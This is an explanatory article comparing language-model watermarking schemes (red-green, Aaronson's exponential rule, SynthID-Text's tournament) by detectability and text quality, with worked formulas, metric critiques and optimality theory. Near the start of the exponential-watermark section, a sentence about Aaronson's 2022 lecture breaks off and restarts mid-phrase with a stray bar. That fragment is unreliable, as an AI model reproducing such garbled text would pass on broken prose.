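# Comparing language model watermarks by detectability and text quality

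## How does a text watermark work, and why might it cost quality?

A text watermark is a statistical signal that the provider of a language model plants in the model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the provider's secret key can test whether the watermarked model wrote a passage, with a known risk of error. Teachers might test essays this way, and platforms might test suspected propaganda. AI developers might also use the test to avoid training new models on the output of old ones.

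In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed a watermark while on leave at OpenAI, described two other ways to trace machine-written text. A provider can log everything its models write and search the log, at some risk to its users' privacy. Or someone can train a classifier to tell human from machine prose, which gets harder as models write more like people. A watermark avoids both problems, but it changes how the model picks words, which may make the text worse.

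Most schemes have a setting, the watermark strength, that controls how much they bias the choice of words. Raising it improves detectability (how reliably the key holder can tell marked text from other text) but usually lowers text quality. Researchers disagree about which scheme gives the best detection for the least loss of quality. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, report a better trade-off for the scheme they built at Google DeepMind than for an older scheme. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MARKMYWORDS*, had earlier compared four schemes, none of them their own, and ranked that older scheme first.

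### From probabilities to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The software then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This step, called the softmax, gives every token a probability, and together these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

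Providers often reshape the distribution before drawing a token from it. The best-known control is temperature, a number that the software divides the logits by. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, one above 1 flattens it, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Providers may also draw only from the most likely tokens.

A watermark depends on how much chance remains in the choice of each token after all this. Entropy measures that chance as the sum, over all possible tokens, of each token's probability times the negative logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between tokens at 98% and 2% has only 0.14 bits. Aaronson's example of low entropy is the phrase "The ball rolls down the", after which the model's probability for "hill" is more than 99%.

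A watermark replaces the random draw, wholly or partly, with one that the key holder can check later. The software feeds the last few tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random to outsiders but is always the same for the same input. It uses that number to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then favours tokens with high scores. To test a passage, the detector recomputes the scores from the key and the text, and checks whether the passage's tokens score higher than expected by chance. It needs neither the prompt nor the model. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* that the best-known schemes all fit this pattern, but differ in the kind of score and in the rule that combines scores with probabilities.

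### The red-green watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest possible score, a colour. At each position, the keyed random numbers put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and samples the next token as usual. A new hash produces new lists at the next position, so no token is green at every position.

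An even simpler version forbids red tokens altogether, but this would block "Obama" after "Barack" half the time, even though it is almost always the next word. Adding δ instead still allows a very probable red token. The watermark's strength depends mainly on δ and secondarily on γ, and it is strongest with a small green list and a large δ.

Detection comes down to counting. Someone who writes without the key hits a green token with probability γ, so a passage of T tokens should contain about γT of them. If the detector counts G green tokens, it computes

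z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. Take 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, of which 150 are green. Chance predicts 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The excess of 50 gives z = 50 / 7.07 = 7.07. (That the same figure turns up twice is a coincidence.) Unmarked text would reach such a count less than once in a trillion passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which 129 green tokens out of 200 would pass, and which implies about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts.

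The formula assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others, which isn't true when text repeats. If a token's colour depends on the token before it, a phrase that happens to be green is green every time it occurs, so the detector could mistake repetitive human writing for watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

How far δ moves the choice depends on the distribution it meets. If green tokens together have probability P before the bias, they have

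P′ = e^δ P / (1 + (e^δ − 1)P)

after it. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. Where the model is undecided and P is 0.50, the bias raises it to 0.88. Where the model is nearly sure of a red token and only 0.02 is left for green, the bias raises it to 0.13. The second shift leaves far fewer green tokens for the detector to count. It also does more harm, because each extra green token there is one that the model considered a poor continuation.

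Computer code is full of such positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, where the first few tokens almost determine the rest. In a hypothetical program of 200 tokens, every position offers one token at 98% and another at 2%, and exactly one of the two is green. Without a watermark, the program would contain about 4 unlikely tokens. With δ = 2 it would contain about 13, any of which might be a bug, and the expected z would be only 1.8, too low to detect the watermark. Real code is more varied than this, but experiments support the same conclusion. Piet and colleagues tested two open models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found that settings that marked ordinary prose with little loss of quality noticeably damaged code.

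Prose allows the scheme more choice of tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, continue news articles for 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. They had proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens that depends on spike entropy, a variant of entropy that falls when one token dominates the distribution. For these texts the bound was 142, and the measured average was 159.5. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts at a threshold of z = 4. It mainly missed low-entropy texts, often passages that the model had memorised. When the researchers excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, it caught all the rest.

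Entropy also depends on how developers train the model. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues could detect a different watermark in 35 tokens of text from two base models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. On Alpaca-7B, which was tuned to follow instructions, they could detect it at the same significance level in only about a quarter of responses, though the median response was around 100 tokens long. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. Results from the small models of 2022 and 2023 may therefore overstate how well a watermark works on a current model.

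### The exponential watermark

Aaronson's scheme dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*|

A text watermark can replace the model's random draw of each token with a pseudorandom one that looks the same to anyone without the key. In the version described in the AXRP interview, each candidate token has a probability p from the model and a keyed random number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p).

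Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities p of 0.8 and 0.2, and their random numbers r are 0.5 and 0.9. The first scores r^(1/p) = 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and the second scores 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the less likely token wins. If the second token's number had been 0.8, it would have scored 0.33 and lost. An unlikely token needs an r very close to 1 to win, and over random values of r, each token wins with exactly its own probability p. This is because the negative logarithm of r follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, and dividing it by p gives an exponential distribution with rate p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) has the smallest of these values. The chance that a given token has the smallest value is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which equals p because the probabilities sum to 1.

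The detector doesn't have access to p, but it can recompute r for each token in the passage and add up log(1/(1 − r)). Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. When two tokens are equally likely, the watermark picks the one with the larger r, which raises the average to 1.5. Two hundred such tokens would total about 300 instead of 200, a gap of seven standard deviations. When only one token is possible, as in a list of the first 200 prime numbers, the average stays at 1. According to Aaronson, the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so text with half the entropy must be four times as long.

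The basic scheme has no strength setting, because the probabilities and random numbers fully determine the choice, but others have added one. Piet and colleagues skip the watermark at a random share of positions, which weakens it. Gloaguen and colleagues add a parameter δ that shrinks the influence of the model's probabilities, which makes the watermark stronger than Aaronson's but gives up his guarantee about the probabilities. The scheme is called "Gumbel" in some papers, "AAR" in others, and the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme" in Aaronson's later talk *Theory and AI Alignment*.

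### The tournament watermark

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme, picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each of m layers. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-layer score advances, with ties broken at random. The software then pairs the winners and compares their second-layer scores, and so on until one token is left. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a passage over all layers.

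Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers, which if run literally would require drawing more than a billion candidates for each token. A formula gives the same result without drawing them. If tokens with score 1 have total probability P before a layer, that layer multiplies the probability of each of them by 2 − P, and of every other token by 1 − P. One layer therefore raises P from 0.50 to 0.75 when the model is undecided, but only from 0.02 to just under 0.04 when the model is nearly certain of a token with score 0.

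The strength of the watermark depends on the number of layers and the number of competitors per match. More layers add evidence per token, with diminishing returns because each layer uses up some of the entropy. Using more than two competitors per match strengthens the watermark further, and Dathathri and colleagues treat this as the setting that trades quality for detection. The trade-off comes from how the extra competitors change the probabilities on average.

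### What "distortion-free" means

At the position discussed earlier, one token has a probability of 98% and another has 2%. If the key is equally likely to favour either token, the formulas above give the following probabilities for the unlikely one.

| Scheme | Key favours the unlikely token | Key favours the likely token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 0.131 | 0.003 | 0.067 |
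| Tournament, one layer, two competitors | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Tournament, one layer, three competitors | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.029 |

The two-competitor tournament changes the odds under any one key, but the changes cancel when averaged over all keys. The red-green bias, by contrast, more than triples the average chance of the unlikely token. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a sampling rule distortion-free if, for every next-token distribution, its probability of selecting each token, averaged over random keys, equals the probability the model gave that token. The tournament and Aaronson's rule both meet this condition.

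The definition covers one token. To extend it to a whole text, Kuditipudi and colleagues assume that no part of the random key is used twice. Their scheme uses a long list of random numbers shared with the detector, and the guarantee holds for a text no longer than the list. Schemes that hash the preceding words lack this guarantee, because the same few words may recur and produce the same scores, which favor the same continuation each time. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore say that Aaronson's scheme is not distortion-free, and they report visible repetition on prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies.

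Aaronson told AXRP that his scheme involves "zero degradation" of quality. The two positions are compatible because they cover different amounts of text. His claim holds for a single token, provided the random numbers look random to the reader, while the other position concerns whole texts. Dathathri and colleagues rank the competing definitions of preserved quality by strength, from one token to one text to many texts. They meet the one-text definition by switching the watermark off wherever the preceding four tokens have already occurred in the same response. This makes the watermark somewhat less detectable, since those positions carry no signal.

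Even the stronger guarantees hold only on average over keys, while a provider may use one key for months. With a single key, Aaronson's rule gives the same answer to the same prompt every time unless something else adds randomness. A reader who sees only one answer would not notice this loss of diversity.

### Stronger bias or longer text

A red-green watermark is easier to detect when a larger share of the tokens are green or the text is longer. If the green share exceeds γ by d in a text of T tokens, then z = d√T / √(γ(1 − γ)), so z grows in proportion to the excess and with the square root of the length. With γ = 0.5, a passage that is 75% green has a z of 3.5 at 50 tokens, 7.07 at 200 and 14.1 at 800. Only the first of these falls below the detection threshold.

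Raising δ increases d. In the experiment of Kirchenbauer and colleagues with 200-token texts and γ = 0.5, the detector caught 76.7% of texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5. But a larger δ also moves the distribution further from the one the model computed. In the imaginary program, δ = 5 would raise the expected z from 1.8 to 10.6, but about 75 of the 200 tokens would be the unlikely choice. *WaterJudge* (Molenda, Liusie and Gales, 2024) reports a milder effect in summaries and translations. Strong watermarks lowered the quality as judged by another language model, while weak ones preserved it but were hard to detect.

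A longer text provides more evidence without changing the token probabilities at any position. At δ = 2, the program would pass the threshold at roughly 1,000 tokens, with the same proportion of unlikely tokens as before. Apart from the recurring phrases that cause problems for hash-based schemes, there is no reason to expect the watermark to make a longer text read worse. But the provider sets the bias and rarely the length. A two-sentence reply has perhaps 50 tokens, so marking it reliably requires either a stronger bias or a scheme that extracts more signal from each token.

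## How is a trade-off curve drawn, and when does one scheme beat another?

To draw a trade-off curve, researchers pick a model and a set of prompts, have the model write a text for each prompt at one watermark strength, and measure the average detectability and quality of the texts. These two averages give one operating point. They repeat this at other strengths to get more points. In *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024), each plotted point is an average over 500 prompts.

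The line through the points is sometimes drawn only for presentation. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026), for example, draws each line as a smooth S-shaped function that follows a scheme's best points with some tolerance. Comparisons between two schemes on such a plot should use the points.

### Measuring detection

A detector gives each text a score, such as the z-score of the red-green watermark, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Researchers usually set a maximum FPR and report the highest TPR they can reach within it. *RMCW* (2026), which presents a watermark meant to survive deletions, uses maximums of 1% and 5%. *SoK* (2024), a survey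 of watermarks for AI-generated content, gives 0.1% as an example of a suitably low FPR.

Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100% instead of using a fixed threshold. *WaveDetect* (2026) explains that it also equals the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

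Most of this range is of no practical use. A detector that flags 30% of human essays would be impractical, yet FPRs above 1% make up 99% of the average. A detector that caught nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. Real detectors can have a milder form of this problem. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) tested detectors that don't rely on a watermark and mentions one with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at an FPR of 1%.

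AUROC also saturates. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared nine watermarks in six languages, and six of the nine had an AUROC above 0.995. At this level, small differences in AUROC can mean large differences in TPR at a strict threshold. The following table gives the TPRs for three values of AUROC in an idealised case, where the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow two normal distributions with the same spread.

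| AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.995 | 91% | 71% | 27% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 54% |

The last column uses a realistic false-alarm rate of one per 100,000 texts. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) set their detectors to the same rate in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. In that column, a gain of 0.004 in AUROC doubles the share of texts caught.

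All these measures depend on which unwatermarked texts serve as negatives. *RMCW* uses human continuations of the same passages. Park and colleagues mainly use the same model's output without the watermark, so that only the watermark differs. When they repeated the test with human texts, the AUROCs of all nine schemes stayed within 0.003 of the first results. *I Know You Did Not Write That!* (2023), however, reports more false positives on unwatermarked machine text than on human text, and attributes this to the resemblance between marked and unmarked machine text. But resemblance alone shouldn't cause false positives in a test that depends on a secret key. Repetition seems a likelier cause, since it breaks the assumption that each token is independent evidence. A teacher needs to know the FPR on human essays, which a result with machine negatives doesn't directly measure.

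Some papers use F0.5, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged texts that really carry the watermark, and gives precision more weight. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, it works out as

F0.5 = 1.25 × TPR / (0.25 + TPR + FPR).

A score of 0.90 can therefore mean that the detector catches 64% of marked texts with no false alarms, or that it catches 90% but flags 10% of unmarked texts. Only the first detector might be useful in a school. The useful range of scores is also narrow, because a detector that flags every text scores 0.56. Precision depends on how common watermarked text is. If only one text in ten were watermarked, half of the texts the second detector flagged would be unmarked.

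A p-value is the probability that an unwatermarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite existing texts with a watermark. In most of their comparisons of prose, they report the median p-value over 100 passages. This measure doesn't saturate, because a stronger signal always lowers it, but it doesn't show how much p-values vary between passages.

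Their experiments with computer code report both the median p-value and the detection rate, and show that the median alone can mislead. They used the exponential watermark and a p-value threshold of 0.001. When Llama-3.2-1B rewrote the code at a temperature of 1.4, the median p-value was about one in a billion, but the detector missed 28% of the programs. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the median was about 0.005, which fails the threshold, but the detector caught 41%. The small model's median is also misleading because only 16% of its programs still worked. Among those, the median p-value was about 0.03 and the detector caught 29%. Broken code often repeats itself, which inflates the detection rate.

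Watermark size is the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark at a stated FPR. It is easier to relate to practice because a provider knows how long its replies are. For the red-green scheme, the z formula gives T = z²γ(1 − γ)/d², where d is the share of green tokens minus γ. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of z = 4, a text that is 75% green needs 64 tokens and a text that is 60% green needs 400. The measure works because evidence accumulates as a text gets longer. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the z-scores of watermarked texts kept growing with length, even after attacks, while those of human texts stayed low.

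A single figure for size still leaves out texts that end before the detector has enough evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues failed to detect the watermark in about three quarters of Alpaca-7B's responses, so an average size would depend heavily on how one counted these responses.

### How accurate is a 1% false positive rate?

Suppose that researchers score 1,000 unwatermarked texts and set the threshold so that ten of them score above it. The measured FPR is 1%, but the true rate at that threshold could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8% (a 95% interval), because the estimate is based on only ten texts. This error also affects the measured TPR. In the idealised case above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%, but with a threshold that is off by this much, researchers could measure anything from 40% to 59%. Adding more watermarked texts doesn't reduce this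 error, because it comes from the unwatermarked sample. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold would be based on just one text.

A watermark can avoid this problem because the scores of unmarked text can be predicted from theory. The detector's threshold can then be calculated from the formula, without any negatives. This works only if the theory's assumptions hold, and researchers didn't check them very carefully at first. According to Fernandez and colleagues in 2023, earlier papers had used only about 500 negatives, far too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

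Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests, on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys each, for both the red-green and the exponential watermark. False positives were much more common than the z-test predicted. One ordinary article about a genus of insects got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it kept repeating the same few tokens. They replaced the normal approximation with the exact distribution of each score and, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested, counted each repeated phrase only once. The measured false-positive rates then matched the theory, except for a small gap in schemes that ignore the preceding words.

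Even a correct formula for the false positive rate (FPR) may hold only on average over keys. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), in which AI agents design new watermarks, illustrates this with a deliberately bad scheme. The key splits the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. Averaged over keys, the FPR is at most 1%. But if a provider draws a key that puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most human writing.

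Researchers handle this problem differently. For each measure, *AutoMark* reports the worst result among five keys. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tried 50 keys, kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text came closest to the theory, and then checked the FPR on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. Both methods are reasonable, and a provider could also choose its key the second way, but results from the worst key aren't comparable with results from a key selected for its p-values.

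### Points, curves and crossings

One operating point Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on any measured axis and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier.

This comparison may leave several schemes unranked, as the results of Park and colleagues show. They measured one setting of each scheme, using AUROC for detection and the change in median perplexity (roughly, how much less predictable the text becomes) for quality. Their own scheme, LUNA, scores 0.9959 and 0.045. It dominates the exponential watermark, at 0.9876 and 1.310, but not SynthID-Text, which detects slightly better, at 0.9972 and 0.463. Four of the nine points lie on the frontier, and choosing between them means deciding how much extra perplexity to accept for a 0.001 gain in AUROC.

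Small differences between points may also be caused by something other than the schemes. In the same comparison, EWD dominates the plain red-green watermark, with a perplexity change of 1.115 against 1.290. But Park and colleagues describe EWD as generating text in the same way and changing only the detector, which gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. The difference in perplexity must therefore come from different settings or from chance.

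Each strength setting of a watermarking scheme gives one point, and together these points form a curve. One curve dominates another if, for every point on the second, the first has a point at least as good in both detectability and text quality, and for at least one of them, a point that is better in at least one of the two. If the curves cross, neither dominates, and the better scheme depends on the balance of detectability and text quality the provider wants.

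Take an invented example. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR of two imaginary schemes, each at three strengths.

| Loss of quality | TPR of scheme A | TPR of scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 40% |
| 5% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 85% | 95% |

If the curves run straight between these points, they cross at a loss of about 6.7%. A's point dominates B's at a loss of 5%, and the reverse is true at 10%, so each inventor can choose a loss that favors their own scheme and still report true measurements on equal terms. An unequal comparison can produce a bigger gap. With A at its weakest setting and B at its strongest, B catches 95% of texts and A only 60%. Neither point dominates the other, but a reader who saw only the detection rates wouldn't know. With 1,000 negatives for each scheme, A's five-point lead in the middle row could also be due to sampling error.

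The measurements that Fernandez and colleagues made in 2023 allow the same trick with real schemes. They had Guanaco-7B, a chat model of the time, answer 1,000 prompts, and measured how similar in meaning the watermarked answers were to unwatermarked ones. They varied δ for the red-green watermark and the temperature for the exponential one. With the scores depending on one preceding token, some of the results were:

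| Setting | Similarity | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 0.62 | 41% |
| Red-green, δ = 3 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Exponential, temperature 0.9 | 0.61 | 51% |
| Exponential, temperature 1.0 | 0.59 | 66% |

The red-green watermark with δ = 2 is detected in far fewer texts than the exponential watermark at temperature 1.0. With δ = 3, the red-green watermark is better in both detectability and text quality. A paper that tested only one value of δ could therefore have reported either result.

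Trade-off curves for different models can also cross. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues compared models of different sizes as rewriters. The larger models produced better text when the watermark was weak, but only small ones could reach very low p-values. The best model therefore depended on how strong the watermark needed to be.

Finally, the ranking depends on what the quality axis measures. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen and colleagues ran several schemes at many strengths on Llama 3.1-8B, with 1,000 prompts and 200-token answers. Using the same texts and detection test each time, they plotted the TPR at 1% FPR against different measures of distortion. The red-green watermark did best when they measured distortion by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A modified one-layer tournament did best under χ² distance.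 Under a measure based on average perplexity, the best was a new scheme they had designed to limit that kind of distortion.

### One watermark in three models

In *WaterJudge*, Molenda and colleagues drew some of the most detailed curves for a single scheme, the red-green watermark. They tested green shares from 0.001 to 0.9 and δ from 0.5 to 8. BART, a specialised summariser with 0.4 billion parameters, and Zephyr-7B, a general chat model with 7.2 billion, summarised 1,024 news articles. The translation model, mBART, has 0.6 billion parameters and translated 3,072 German sentences into English. The researchers grouped the translations in threes because single sentences are too short for detection.

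They plotted F0.5 on the detection axis. For each setting, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F0.5 on the test texts, so the scores are somewhat optimistic and the FPR can vary from point to point along the curve.

The quality scores came from FLAN-T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which compared each watermarked text with unwatermarked text from the same source model. Each score is the probability FLAN-T5 gave to the watermarked text being better, averaged over both orders of the two texts to cancel any preference for the first or second place. A score of 0.5 means that FLAN-T5 favored neither text, and lower scores mean that it favored the unwatermarked one.

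All three models showed a trade-off, but Zephyr, which is larger than BART, lost much less quality. In the most extreme settings, the quality score fell to 0.28 for BART but only to 0.44 for Zephyr. At a moderate setting, with a green share of 0.5 and δ = 4, the watermark was almost equally detectable in both models' text (F0.5 of 0.988 for BART and 0.984 for Zephyr), while quality was 0.450 for BART and 0.491 for Zephyr. Molenda and colleagues suggest that a larger model maintains quality better under the watermark's restrictions. On part of Zephyr's curve, detectability improves with almost no loss of quality.

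A drop in the judge's average quality score from 0.5 to 0.34 can mean the difference between a usable summary and a useless one. At a green share of 0.1 and δ = 8, BART's average quality was 0.336, and the example summary given for this setting is gibberish, with the snooker player Kyren Wilson's name changed to "KYRN WEIRD".

BART's quality can also fall below 0.28. In a separate test with three random seeds, Molenda and colleagues raised δ to 9, and quality fell as low as 0.12. This didn't improve detection, because F0.5 had already reached 1.00 at δ = 6. With δ = 6 and a green share of 0.1, quality was 0.28 or 0.29, so that setting dominates settings with δ = 9 that have the same F0.5 but lower quality. The choice is less obvious when one setting has slightly better detection and the other has better quality. With δ = 6, a green share of 0.7 gave an F0.5 of 0.99 and a quality of about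 0.39. Lowering the green share to 0.4 raised F0.5 to 1.00 but reduced quality by about 0.05.

Part of the damage came from the end token landing on the red list by chance. A model ends its text by choosing this special token, and if it is red after a full stop, the watermark pushes the model to keep writing. This happened to BART and mBART when the green share was below 0.4. With a large δ, the texts became much longer, which made them worse and easier to detect. The test with three seeds deliberately varied the colour lists, and the results changed little for δ of 3 or 6.

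Molenda and colleagues checked their judge, FLAN-T5, by comparing its scores with those of two established automatic measures, UniEval for summaries and COMET for translations. In earlier work, both agreed well with human ratings. The judge's Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the settings in the same order, was 0.986 with UniEval and 0.988 with COMET. Perplexity, the usual measure in watermarking papers, reached 0.922 and 0.940. ROUGE and BLEU, which count words shared with a reference text, did not show the trade-off.

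These correlations are limited evidence because they compare averages over whole settings, which range from harmless to ruinous for the text. Most sensible measures would put those settings in roughly the right order. The correlations don't show that FLAN-T5 can judge a single pair of texts or small differences between good settings. UniEval and FLAN-T5 are also both built on T5, so they may make some of the same errors. Molenda and colleagues collected no human ratings of their own.

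They also asked whether a provider could test settings on one model and use the results for another. Detectability mostly transferred. The F0.5 scores of the same settings had a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, of 0.986 between BART and Zephyr and 0.990 between BART and mBART. Quality transferred less well, with correlations of 0.927 between BART and mBART and 0.826 between BART and Zephyr. The correlation with Zephyr was lower because its quality held up under weak watermarks that already reduced BART's somewhat. In a first trial, the researchers fitted a curve to BART's results and used a few measurements from each of the other models to predict that model's full curve.

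The best setting may differ from model to model. With mBART, small green lists gave better translations than large ones at equal detectability, although Molenda and colleagues generally advise against small lists because their effects are hard to predict. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* similarly warns that, for another variant of the scheme, a setting with the best trade-off on one model may not have it on another.

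*WaterJudge* covers only one scheme, so its curves can help a provider choose γ and δ but can't show whether an exponential or tournament watermark would do better. Its quality scores all come from one small judge. It also tests only unaltered text, which may understate the benefit of strong settings. Once F0.5 reaches 1.00, a larger δ seems only to lower quality, but it might help the watermark survive editing. In the 2023 experiment with Guanaco-7B, Fernandez and colleagues found that raising δ from 3 to 4 increased the TPR from 77% to 88% on untouched text, and from 30% to 58% after they randomly replaced about 30% of the tokens.

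## What does theory say about the best attainable trade-off?

Once researchers specify a detector and a limit on distortion, they can use theory to look for the best possible scheme, whereas experiments can only compare existing ones. Several groups have solved this problem since 2023. Their optimal schemes differ, mostly because the groups measured distortion in different ways.

### Maximising the score

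Gloaguen and colleagues start from the detector, which usually adds up the keyed scores of a text's tokens. A watermark should therefore favour tokens with high scores. Let p be the model's next-token distribution, g the keyed scores at one position, and q the distribution the watermark draws from instead of p. The expected score of the chosen token is the sum of q_u × g_u over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

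If detectability is all that matters, the best q always picks the token with the highest score. This rule doesn't use the model's probabilities, so the output would be an unreadable string of random tokens, though any key holder could detect the watermark. A usable watermark therefore needs a limit on how far q may move from p.

One such limit uses the KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_u log(q_u / p_u),

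which is zero when q equals p and grows as q favours tokens that the model considered unlikely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Instead of capping the divergence, one can put a price of 1/δ on each nat and maximise

Σ q_u g_u − (1/δ) KL(q‖p).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one token to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to q_u must be the same for every token:

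g_u − (1/δ)(log(q_u / p_u) + 1) = constant.

Solving for q_u gives

q_u ∝ p_u · e^(δ·g_u).

If green tokens score 1 and red tokens score 0, this rule multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Adding δ to the green logits has the same effect, so the solution is the red-green watermark.

The same δ changes the model's distribution by different amounts at different positions. Where green tokens have half the probability, δ = 2 raises their share to 0.88. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.50), or about 0.33 nats. Where green tokens have only 2%, the same δ raises their share to 0.13, and the divergence is 0.14 nats. The first position gains 0.38 green tokens on average and the second 0.11, so the watermark gains more signal per nat where the probability is more evenly split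 between green tokens and the rest. Forcing a green token would produce a divergence of 0.69 nats at the first position and 3.9 at the second.

Using the same δ everywhere also divides the distortion well between positions. A small further increase in score adds the same number of nats of distortion at each position, so no reallocation could produce more signal for the same total. A fixed cap on each token's distortion would lack this property, because it would allow as much distortion where the next token is nearly certain as where it is uncertain.

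### Which limit leads to which scheme

Different limits on distortion lead to different watermarks. The designer must choose how to measure distortion and whether the limit applies under every key or only on average over keys. Gloaguen and colleagues show that the best-known schemes all solve some version of this problem, and they derive two new schemes based on perplexity.

| Measure of distortion | Where the limit applies | Resulting scheme |
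|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Every key | Red-green |
| KL divergence, fixed at zero | Average over keys | Exponential |
| χ² distance | Every key | One-layer tournament and its extension, the χ² scheme |
| χ² distance from the previous layer | Every key | Full tournament (SynthID-Text) |
| Rise in log-perplexity | Every key | Hard-PPL (new) |
| Rise in log-perplexity | Average over keys | Soft-PPL (new) |

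The χ² distance is the sum of (q_u − p_u)² / p_u over all tokens. It penalises large increases in the probability of unlikely tokens more heavily than KL divergence does. The one-layer tournament is the solution at one particular strength. The χ² scheme extends this to any strength, whereas SynthID-Text can only add whole competitors to a match.

A limit on the average over keys lets the watermark change the probabilities much more under a single key. It may put all the probability on one token, as the exponential scheme does, as long as the choices balance out over many keys. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that, when scores vary continuously, some optimal scheme of this kind makes no random choices once the key is fixed. They also measured how much this reduces the variety of a model's answers.

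Soft-PPL picks the token with the largest g_u + λ log p_u, where λ is just large enough to keep average perplexity within the limit. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) and the limit allows no rise in perplexity, λ equals 1 and the rule becomes the exponential watermark.

The framework takes the score distribution as given, and a different distribution can change the result. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) instead optimises the score function for low-entropy text. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, HeavyWater solves the same problem as the exponential scheme, but with heavier-tailed scores. In their tests of soft-PPL, however, heavier tails made the trade-off worse, so no single score distribution seems to be best for every scheme.

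### A worked example

Which watermark does best can depend on the measure, as an invented example shows. At half the positions in a text, the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. At the other half, it gives one token 98% and another 2%. At every position, the key randomly makes one of the two tokens green and the other red.

Suppose that three rules each produce text that is 72% green, so that the detector counts the same number of green tokens on average. The first is the red-green rule with δ = 2, the second minimises χ² distance, and the third minimises perplexity. Their average costs per token are:

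| Rule | KL divergence (nats) | χ² distance | Change in log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | **0.202** | 0.451 | +0.091 |
| Minimum χ² | 0.215 | **0.369** | +0.012 |
| Minimum perplexity | 0.231 | 0.384 | **−0.019** |

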